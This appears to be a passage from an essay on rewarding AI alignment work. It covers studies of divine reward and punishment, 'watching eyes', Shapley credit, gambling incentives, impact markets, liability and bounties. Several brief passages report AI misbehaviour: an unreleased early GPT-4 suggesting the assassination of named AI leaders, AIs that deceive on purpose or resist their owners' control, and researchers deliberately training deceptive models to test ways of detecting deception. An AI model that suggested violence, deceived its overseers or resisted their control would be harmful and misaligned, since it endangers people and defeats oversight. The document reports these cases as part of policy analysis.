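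Other studies that Bendixen and colleagues review have equally mixed results. The Ik of Uganda gave more to a needy member of their community after a reminder that spirits might punish them. But Ge and colleagues, who also used games with a culturally varied sample, found no clear link between fear of divine punishment and donations to charity.

### Promised reward and threatened punishment

For a selfish player in the public goods game, a reward and an equal penalty work equally well, but belief in divine reward and belief in divine punishment don't seem to be equally effective. Lang and colleagues also asked participants whether each god rewards people. In the die game, believing in a rewarding god changed the odds of putting a coin in the distant stranger's cup instead of one's own by −2%, with a 95% range from −14% to +11%, so a benefit as large as the 26% for watching and punishing is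 unlikely. In the dictator game, people who believed in a rewarding god gave slightly less, though chance could explain the difference. Belief in divine rewards could not account for the earlier study's results either, according to HECC's *Benjamin Grant Purzycki & CERC in Nature*, a statement from a research centre at the University of British Columbia.

This result counts against the idea that the prospect of an unseen reward will reduce free riding. But players were asked only whether their god rewards people at all, not whether it would reward them for what they did with the coins. They also listed what pleases their god, but Bendixen and colleagues analysed only what angers it. A closer test would check whether people who think generosity pleases their god give more.

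#### Heaven, hell and crime

Shariff and Rhemtulla (2012), in *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates*, compared surveys of 143,197 people in 67 countries with official statistics on ten crimes. In almost every country, more people believed in heaven than in hell, and crime was higher where the gap was wider. When the other belief was held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in belief in hell went with a fall of nearly two standard deviations in crime, while the same increase in belief in heaven went with a rise of about that size. The pattern in average crime remained after they controlled for income, inequality, imprisonment and several other factors.

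There is reason to doubt effects this large. Two coefficients of nearly 2 with opposite signs are possible only if the two beliefs are highly correlated, at 0.87 or above. It also follows that neither belief alone can explain more than about 7% of the variation in crime between countries. The result therefore depends on the relatively small gap between the beliefs, and any other difference between countries with wide and narrow gaps could be responsible for it.

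The results for individual crimes are weaker too. Shariff and Rhemtulla advise trusting only results that pass a strict statistical threshold, because they ran so many tests. With the controls included, only assault, rape, theft and drug crime pass it for both beliefs. Recorded rates of these crimes depend heavily on whether victims report them and what the police pursue. Homicide, which is harder to hide, does not pass. Shariff and Rhemtulla also acknowledge that country-level data can't show that believers in heaven are the ones committing the crimes.

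#### Forgiveness is not a reward

An experiment that Shariff and Rhemtulla describe is more informative about individuals. Christians spent ten minutes writing about a forgiving God, a punishing God, a forgiving or punishing human, or something neutral. They then solved anagrams and paid themselves for their correct answers. Those who had written about a forgiving God overpaid themselves by nearly $2 on average, compared with less than 50 cents in the other groups.

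A god who forgives everyone offers people the same thing whether or not they cheat. Belief in heaven may work similarly if people expect to get in however they behave. The anagram experiment suggests that expecting such forgiveness could make people behave worse. None of this shows what people would do for a reward they could get only by helping.

Few experiments have reminded people of divine reward in particular. A 2016 review, *The Influence of Divine Rewards and Punishments on Religious Prosociality*, argues that such rewards may matter as well as punishments. It cites a finding that thoughts of God made people take more morally neutral risks but fewer immoral ones. Believers may expect good fortune in return for good behaviour. This evidence is indirect, and the review calls for more research.

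Visible rewards raise cooperation in the laboratory, so people don't generally ignore rewards. Divine rewards may differ because believers can hope to earn divine favour in many ways, such as prayer, and so don't particularly need to be generous to a stranger. Threatening punishment instead would have its own drawback. *The Emotional Toll of Hell* presents evidence from surveys and experiments that belief in hell makes people less happy.

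### Pictures of eyes

Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and a colleague tested a much simpler kind of watcher, a picture of eyes, in a university tea room. People there were supposed to pay for their drinks through an honesty box, and anyone who drank without paying was free riding on those who did. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* recounts that people paid more when the picture above the box showed eyes than when it showed flowers. *Do Images of 'Watching Eyes' Induce Behaviour That Is More Pro-Social* (Bateson, Callow and colleagues, 2013) summarises later field studies, which reported that pictures of eyes also increased donations to a charity bucket and reduced littering and bicycle theft.

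Some later studies failed to replicate the effect, and others contradicted one another about when it occurs. One found it only when few people were around, and another only when many were. Stefanie Northover and colleagues pooled the research on generosity in two meta-analyses, which Northover describes in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. One looked at how much people gave, across 26 experiments with 2,732 participants. The other looked at whether they gave anything, across 27 experiments with 19,512 participants. Neither found a significant effect.

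In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) objects that the analysis left out the kind of field study in which his group had found the effect. He accepts that the effect is fragile in economic games, but thinks it may be real in places like the tea room, and argues that more laboratory replications can't settle that. In *How do eye cues affect behaviors?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed 216 results from 91 articles, covering a wider range of behaviour, and found a small positive effect. If half of people would do the right thing without the eyes, their estimate implies that about 56% would with them.

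*No effect of ‘watching eyes’* (Rotella, Sparks and colleagues, 2021) compared images of eyes with a real audience. The researchers gave 355 Canadian students $10 each to divide with another participant. Some saw eyes on the computer screen, some saw a blank background, and some knew that the others in the room would see their decision on a whiteboard. The students with a real audience felt more closely watched but gave no more than the rest. Those who saw the eyes didn't feel watched. In the earlier key-pressing experiment, by contrast, students worked harder for charity when others would learn the result.

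The evidence seems stronger for preventing bad behaviour than for increasing generosity. *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food* cites a meta-analysis in which pictures of eyes reliably reduced antisocial behaviour in humans. The die game fits this pattern because putting 15 coins in the stranger's cup is just following the rules. Bendixen and colleagues likewise suggest that belief in moral gods may bring selfish players closer to a fair split without making anyone unusually generous.

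Pictures of eyes are a poor model for a future payer. People know that a picture can't see, so any effect must come from an automatic reaction to a face. Someone who expects an aligned AI to search old records and repay them has reached that view by reasoning and has no face to react to. An imagined watcher is somewhat closer. *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger* (2025) reports that imagining eyes increased altruistic behavior toward a charity but not toward a stranger.

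### From religious believers to alignment researchers

No survey or experiment seems to have measured how many people expect a reward from future people, an aligned AI or simulators, or whether those people do more to help. There are individual statements, such as Leake's advice to care more about repayment by an aligned superintelligence than about money. But Leake already worked on alignment, and a person's stated reason for doing something may not be what made them start.

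Religious belief is an imperfect substitute for belief in acausal trade. Most believers learn their religion as children, repeat it in prayers and ceremonies, and live among people who share it. Their neighbours may also trust, help or marry them because they are devout, so part of the reward is visible and arrives in this life. Ge and colleagues attribute large-scale cooperation to reputation rather than fear of divine punishment. Lang and colleagues let people play alone, but this couldn't remove habits they had learned from having an audience. Someone who comes across acausal trade on an internet forum at 25 has had none of this training.

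Believers are also much more confident. In the mainly Muslim Asian countries that Shariff and Rhemtulla studied, 93% of people said they believed in heaven, whereas the chance of a reward from a cosmic host was only 0.24% in the earlier example. The studies of religion don't show how someone responds to odds that low, because they recorded whether people said their god watches and punishes, not how sure they were.

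The sacrifices in the games were tiny. All the rounds together were worth about a day's wage, so 1.7 extra coins out of 30 in one round came to less than 6% of a day's wage. Averting a microdoom for $100,000 would cost many people more than a year's pay. It also goes far beyond what anyone regards as a fair share, whereas belief in the games seemed to increase giving only up to about an equal split.

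Another difference is that alignment work protects people of every religion and none. In Lang and colleagues' die game, belief in a watchful, punishing god had no reliable effect when the distant stranger belonged to another religion. In the dictator game, it was associated with giving such strangers as many as 1.23 more coins, but this was clear only after they adjusted for how close players felt to the other group. Reminders of God did make players somewhat fairer to outsiders in the die game, so the effect may sometimes extend to people of other religions.

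Religions, however, have persuaded some people to give up careers, fortunes and even their lives, and games played for coins can't reveal sacrifices that large. Someone who took the idea of a cosmic reward as seriously as a monk takes God might make similar sacrifices for alignment. But a monastery also gives its monks food, a home, companions and respect. The alignment field can offer a salary and the respect of colleagues, so it would be hard to tell how much of the work was due to the unseen reward.

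As a rough illustration, suppose that expecting a future reward raised donations by 13%, the same proportion as the increase from 13.5 coins to 15.2. If one potential donor in 100 expected a reward, and donors gave similar amounts, total donations would rise by about 0.13%. The increase would be larger if these people were unusually rich or well placed to help. It would be close to zero if a promised reward motivated people as little as belief in a rewarding god did in the games.

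Researchers could test this directly and cheaply. They could ask LessWrong readers how likely they think it is that someone will one day repay people who helped with alignment, then give each reader $100 and let them privately donate any part of it to alignment research. To separate the effect of this belief from that of general concern about AI, they could show a random half of the readers the best arguments that such a payer exists before they donate, and see whether that half gives more.

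## Who gets the credit, and what conduct the reward encourages

A reward could persuade many people to act without making anyone safer, if it went to people who contributed little or who made things worse. The payer therefore has to work out what each person contributed, and people have to expect the payer to reward useful work more than useless or dangerous work.

### Two ways to measure a contribution

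A person's counterfactual credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Suppose two researchers solve a problem, and the solution is worth 1. If either could have solved it alone, removing one of them changes nothing, so each gets a credit of 0 even though they solved the problem. If it took both of them, removing either leaves the problem unsolved, so each gets a credit of 1, and their total credit is twice what the solution is worth.

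Sempere (2019) points out in *Shapley values* that if people get credit only for what would not have happened without them, neither Newton nor Leibniz deserves any credit for calculus, because each would have invented it without the other. He prefers the Shapley value, a method from game theory in which the credits always add up to the total value of the work. Each person's credit is the average amount they add on joining, taken over every order in which the people could have joined.

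| Order of joining | Added if either would have sufficed | Added if it took both |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, then Bob | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
| Bob, then Ann | Ann 0, Bob 1 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | ½ each | ½ each |

A payer who offers $1 million for the solution and rewards researchers by counterfactual credit would owe nothing if either researcher could have solved the problem alone, and $2 million if both were needed. Under the Shapley value, the payer would always owe a total of $1 million.

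However, dividing a reward by Shapley value can pay people for wasted work. Suppose either researcher could solve the problem alone at a cost of $300,000, and Ann has already started. If Bob joins, he receives $500,000, a profit of $200,000, though he adds nothing. Under counterfactual credit he would receive nothing and would look for something more useful to do. One critic gives a similar example about charity. A donor can give $5,000 to save three lives that another donor is 99.9% certain to save anyway, or to save one life that nobody else will. A simple Shapley calculation favours the three lives, because half the credit for three is more than all the credit for one. Defenders of the method reply that a donor should treat other people's settled decisions as fixed and share credit only for decisions that are still open.

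Counterfactual credit can instead lead people to join a shared project when they would achieve more separately. Sempere imagines 20 people who can either join a project worth 100, which needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. Everyone who joins the shared project gets a counterfactual credit of 100, so they may all join and achieve 100 in total when they could have achieved 200. Their Shapley values are 5 each for joining and 10 each for working separately. Counterfactual credit therefore seems better for choosing what to do once others have decided, and the Shapley value seems better for dividing a fixed fund.

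### Thousands of small contributions

Suppose a campaign to slow down AI development needs 9,000 people's help to succeed. If 10,000 people help, each has a counterfactual credit of 0, because the campaign would have succeeded without that person. If exactly 9,000 help, each has a credit of 1, and a payer using counterfactual credit would owe 9,000 times the value of the campaign. Each person's Shapley value is 1/10,000 in the first case and 1/9,000 in the second. A small contributor who doesn't know how many others will help can therefore predict a reward based on Shapley value much more easily than one based on counterfactual credit.

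For early-stage research, the two methods of assigning credit nearly agree, provided the payer bases rewards on each researcher's chance of success and not on who succeeded. In the earlier example, 100 researchers each had a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a method that works. Adding one researcher to the other 99 raises the group's chance of success by 0.00990 percentage points, and an equal share of the group's total chance is 0.00995 points. A payer who looks only at the outcome would give everything to the researcher who found the method, which gives each researcher nearly the same reward on average but with far more risk.

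The Shapley value is hard to calculate for large groups, because each extra person doubles the number of possible teams, and 30 people can form more than a billion. Sempere notes that a random sample of teams can give a good approximation. But the payer would still need to know what each sampled team would have achieved, and can usually only guess.

Credit also depends on who counts as a separate contributor. In one of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and reminders from a charity bring in another 500,000. If the government counts as one body, the charity gets half the credit for the extra vaccinations, or 250,000. If the government counts as ten bodies that all had to do their part, the charity gets one eleventh, or about 45,000. A research team could increase its share of a reward by claiming it as ten indispensable people instead of one team.

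#### A more capable judge

The LessWrong optimist who put the chance of future rewards at 70% expects a superintelligent humanity to be very good at working out what people did and whether it helped, so he sees little need for helpers to make their work easy to trace. Such a judge might find today's equivalents of Benjamin Jesty, whom Parliament passed over when it paid Edward Jenner. But a conversation that led someone to take up alignment research may leave no trace. Better evidence also can't settle whether Ann deserves 0, ½ or 1, because people can agree on all the facts and still give different answers. Helpers today would have to guess which rule the judge will use.

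Random mistakes by the judge would do less damage than systematic ones. If the judge were equally likely to count one averted microdoom as none or as two, the average reward would be the same as with a perfect judge. But if the judge systematically overlooks work that leaves no public record, people have a reason to publish when they could do more good by mentoring a student or keeping a dangerous finding private.

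### Wanting to be the one who saves the world

Hubinger, comparing ways to divide future resources, thought that dividing them by how much good people had done would create the best incentives for people today. A commenter disagreed and asked him to consider two acts:

- Act A gives a 10% chance that I save the world, and a 90% chance that everyone dies.
- Act B gives a 15% chance that someone else saves the world, and an 85% chance that everyone dies.

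Let V be the money value I place on surviving and R the reward for whoever saves the world. Act A is worth 0.10(V + R) to me, and act B is worth 0.15V. If I care only about myself, I prefer A when 0.10R is greater than 0.05V, that is, when R is more than half of V. If V is $10 million, I prefer A for any reward above $5 million. But compared with B, A lowers the chance of survival by five percentage points, or 50,000 microdooms, which are worth $170 trillion to Americans at the earlier figure of $3.4 billion each.

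Even a little concern for others makes people much less willing to gamble. Someone who cares about every other American 1/34,000 as much as they care about themselves values survival at about $100 billion, and would gamble only for more than $50 billion. The gamble therefore attracts the most selfish and power-hungry people, and those who want a future that most others would dislike. Such people might well value a share of the galaxies at more than $50 billion.

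Smaller rewards can also change the choice when the two acts are almost equally safe. If someone else's chance of success were 10.1% instead of 15%, a reward of just over $100,000 would be enough to make a selfish person choose A. The harm would also be smaller, at 1,000 microdooms.

Counterfactual credit doesn't solve this problem if the judge relies on hindsight. Suppose I choose A and it works. Humanity had a 15% chance of surviving without me and survived with me, so I seem to have added 85 percentage points. But based on what anyone could have known beforehand, my choice lowered the chance of survival from 15% to 10%.

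### Rewards without penalties

If act A fails, nobody is left to fine the person who chose it. When rewards are decided after the danger has passed, the only gamblers left to consider are those who were lucky. As the same commenter argued, if people can't do worse than receive nothing, they have a reason to aim for the largest possible effect without worrying much about whether it will be good or bad.

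Impact certificates have this fault even when everyone survives. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* points out that a disastrous project's certificate is worth nothing, the same as a useless project's. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing enough good for a funder to buy its certificate for $1 million, and otherwise does serious harm. An investor who cares only about average profit would pay up to $100,000 for the certificate, even if everyone agreed that the project would do more harm than good on average. One careless funder is enough to create this incentive, even if most funders are careful, because the price depends on the most generous buyer.

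Ordinary law has a milder version of the same gap. Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they have too little money to compensate those they harm, and such people have too little reason to take care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines whether leading AI companies could pay about $20 billion in damages, most or all of which insurers could feasibly cover. If each life is valued at $10 million, the death of every American would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, or 170,000 times as much.

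### Alignment work that adds to the danger

A payer who rewards only good intentions or good alignment research can still make the world more dangerous. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes several ways alignment work can backfire. It can yield insights that help people build stronger models, produce better tools for AI research, and lead to more useful products, which attract more investment. If a finding averts 10 microdooms by making AI easier to control but adds 15 by bringing dangerous systems closer, a payer who counts only the 10 will reward work that increases the overall risk.

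Guest and colleagues also describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a company worth $500 billion would earn $50 billion by releasing a system, but would lose everything in a catastrophe. It will release the system only if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. At 12%, it holds the system back, and the public faces no risk. If alignment researchers cut the risk to 8%, the company releases the system, and the public then faces an 8% risk. A judge who looked only at the system would reward all the researchers, because each of them made it safer.

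Another problem is that aligning an AI with its users can help them do harm. As Guest and colleagues recount, OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only later trained it to refuse harmful requests. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the early version suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave their names. OpenAI never released that version. Guest and colleagues still think alignment work is very beneficial overall, and advise public funders to favour work that reduces large risks without making products much more useful. Funders who followed this advice would also direct money to where free riding is worst.

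A more general reward for public goods would have the same problems. A comment on *being an individual alignment grantmaker*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that progress in AI consists largely of knowledge and software, which are themselves public goods. Buyers who rewarded public goods in general would therefore want to pay for faster AI. They would also see its benefits long before its worst harms.

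### Owners of AI companies

The largest rewards today go to people who own shares in AI companies. One LessWrong user turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because he didn't want to signal that starting another AI lab was good for safety. By the time he wrote about it, Anthropic was planning to raise money at a $170 billion valuation. A $100,000 investment might have grown to as much as $17 million, before accounting for dilution from new shares.

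He was objecting to a plan for sharing the benefits of advanced AI by letting people everywhere buy shares in the companies that build it. He thought the founders and early investors had made a catastrophe more likely, and that the plan would reward them with extra wealth or influence over the future while giving nothing to people who had stayed out for everyone's sake.

Another user replied that his money would have been trivial beside everyone else's, so investing it would have changed nothing. This reply measures credit by counterfactual effect, which excuses almost everyone. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of the same harmful AI model, when one copy would do all the damage. Each has a counterfactual effect of zero, because the other nine would have released it anyway, but the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the damage.

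The claim that his money made no difference may also be wrong. A third user argued that early investors were harder to replace than later ones, and that much of Anthropic's early talent joined because people concerned about safety seemed to endorse the company. Investors also have a reason to keep quiet about a company's faults and to oppose regulation that would lower its value.

People disagree about whether Anthropic has raised the risk, and some of those who replied thought its safety work and products did a lot of good. A defender of the plan argued that confiscating gains made under the existing rules would be wrong, but that governments could tax the largest gains more heavily, for example with an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion. Such a tax would narrow the gap between investors and those who abstained, but it would fall equally on careful and reckless companies.

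Paying people who abstained would be harder still. Almost no one has invested in Anthropic, so the payer would need to know who had a real offer and why they refused it. One reader asked the user for older proof that he had refused because of the risk rather than because he expected a poor return. The earliest proof the user could find was a comment from 2023.

### Testing the remedies

The gamble between acts A and B is a simple way to test the proposed remedies. The table shows what each act is worth on average to a selfish person who values survival at $10 million. The original reward for saving the world is $20 million.

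| Rule | Act A: gamble | Act B: leave it to someone safer |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million for whoever saves the world | $3.0 million | $1.5 million |
| The same, but nothing for an act that looked harmful beforehand | $1.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Reward capped at $2 million | $1.2 million | $1.5 million |
| A $10 million share for everyone, of which a gambler loses half | $1.5 million | $3.0 million |
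| $20 million reward, but a 50% chance of a $5 million fine before the outcome | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |

All four remedies remove the reason to gamble in this example, but each has a cost.

#### Judging by the evidence at the time

If the payer bases rewards on the chance of success that the evidence supported when a person acted, careful researchers whose projects failed still get something, while people who gambled and got lucky get nothing. The payer shouldn't use the person's own estimate of that chance, because doing so would favour the overconfident.

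Denis, an organiser of Impact Markets, proposed a rule that rewards a project only if it looked good and not risky before it began. He added that his team could hide certificates or cap their value, and that ordinary prize contests have the same weakness without regularly causing disasters. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* replies that funders who know a project succeeded will tend to overestimate how good it looked beforehand, and that many will ignore a complicated rule and pay for whatever they like. Even careful judges may disagree. One critic asked whether founding OpenAI or Anthropic was a good idea given the evidence at the time, and people who know the field well would give opposite answers.

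A far more capable judge could reduce hindsight bias, but the rule also gives people a reason to avoid learning about risks. A lab that never tests its model for dangerous behaviour can later say that it had no evidence of danger. To prevent this, the judge would have to estimate what a careful lab would have discovered, and that estimate can also be wrong.

#### Capping the reward

The commenter who proposed acts A and B suggested a fairly low cap on rewards, so that someone among the most helpful 1% of people would receive about as much as someone who saved the world. A cap requires less judgement than the other remedies, and it may only slightly weaken the motive to help, since extra wealth usually matters less to people who already have a lot.

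A cap on the reward weakens the incentive for people who make large sacrifices or doubt that they will be paid. With a $2 million cap, giving up $100,000 is worthwhile only for someone who thinks they have at least a 5% chance of receiving the full amount. A researcher who gives up $355,000 a year for ten years loses $3.55 million, more than the maximum reward. The cap also doesn't stop every gamble. A selfish person with a 10% chance of saving the world would still go ahead if somebody else had up to a 12% chance, so the cap limits the harm in this case to 20,000 microdooms.

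#### A share that harmful conduct reduces

Another participant in the same discussion wanted to discourage recklessness without threatening anyone with torture. Everyone would start with one share of the future and lose part of it for endangering the world, but no one's share could fall below zero. Someone whose acts destroyed two thirds of all possible timelines would keep a third of a share.

The commenter replied that this would not deter a gambler who is unsure whether a plan is sound. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the plan is unsound and kills everyone in 99% of timelines, and a 20% chance that it is sound and saves everyone in 99% of them. If the gambler survives, the chance that the plan was sound is about 96%. The judge would then usually find that the plan had destroyed only 1% of timelines and take away only 1% of the gambler's share. The penalty works only if the judge considers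 how dangerous the plan looked beforehand, so the scheme depends on the previous remedy.

It also does nothing about free riding, because a person who does nothing to help keeps the same full share as a person who gives up $100,000 to avert a microdoom. A bonus for helpers would restore the incentive to help, but if it were large enough, it would also bring back the incentive to gamble.

#### Collateral and insurance

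Readers of *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* suggested that anyone seeking a later reward should first put down money as collateral, which the funder can destroy if the project turns out to be harmful. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of earning $1 million, a 10% chance of doing serious harm and an 80% chance of doing nothing. Eliminating its expected profit would require at least $1 million in collateral, which few independent researchers have. The rule would therefore exclude many of the small contributors the rewards were meant for, and it would discourage good projects that carry some risk.

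Insurance would let poorer people take part, because an insurer would put up the collateral and charge each project according to its risk. The insurer would also have a reason to examine each project before it began. But somebody trustworthy would have to decide afterwards how much harm a project had done, and neither the collateral nor the policy would be worth anything after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

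#### Fines before a catastrophe

A fine can still work if the authorities impose it before the worst happens. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) discusses the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal that courts add punitive damages when an AI causes a smaller harm of a kind linked to catastrophic risk. If some form of carelessness caused a million small accidents for every catastrophe that killed all Americans, courts would have to add $3.4 billion to the damages for each accident to cover the danger. If it caused only 1,000 small accidents per catastrophe, they would have to add $3.4 trillion each time, which hardly any company could pay.

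Courts and juries would have to estimate these ratios with almost no data. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* doubts that such noisy penalties would make companies more careful, and warns that they may violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. It favors government insurance with risk-based premiums. Robin Hanson has suggested a simpler formula that multiplies the damages by a fixed number once for each of eight warning signs that contributed to the harm, such as an AI that deceived people on purpose or resisted its owners' control. If the number were 3, four warning signs would multiply the damages by 81. This formula is easier to apply, but somebody still has to choose the number.

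*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends making developers liable for catastrophes whether or not they were at fault, but only up to a limit, as in the nuclear industry. A limit lets insurers cover the risk. It also leaves the developer with no financial reason to prevent losses above it, although bankruptcy would limit what a company pays anyway.

Extinction Bounties, a website about deterring dangerous research, proposes that governments prohibit the development of unsafe AI and fine offenders even if no accident occurs. The first person to expose an offender would collect the fine. Developers would need insurance against these fines, so insurers would audit them and charge risky ones higher premiums. Suppose a company expects to gain $10 billion from prohibited work. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the fine must be more than $100 billion to deter it. If the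 bounty raises that chance to 50% by tempting employees to report the work, a fine of just over $20 billion is enough, which is close to what insurers might cover.

The bounty would make it hard for people in a lab to trust one another, since any colleague could be secretly collecting evidence. Extinction Bounties presents this as an advantage, because it makes secret projects harder to run. But safety also depends on staff admitting mistakes and reporting worrying results to one another, and they would be less willing to do so if a colleague could use what they said to claim a large reward.

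Extinction Bounties would also leave the definition of the offence "a little fuzzy", with existing models generally allowed and more powerful ones probably not. A vague rule makes it harder for companies to find loopholes, but it also threatens people who study dangerous behaviour to prevent it. Some alignment researchers deliberately train models to deceive to test ways of detecting deception, and an ambitious colleague could report them under a loose definition.
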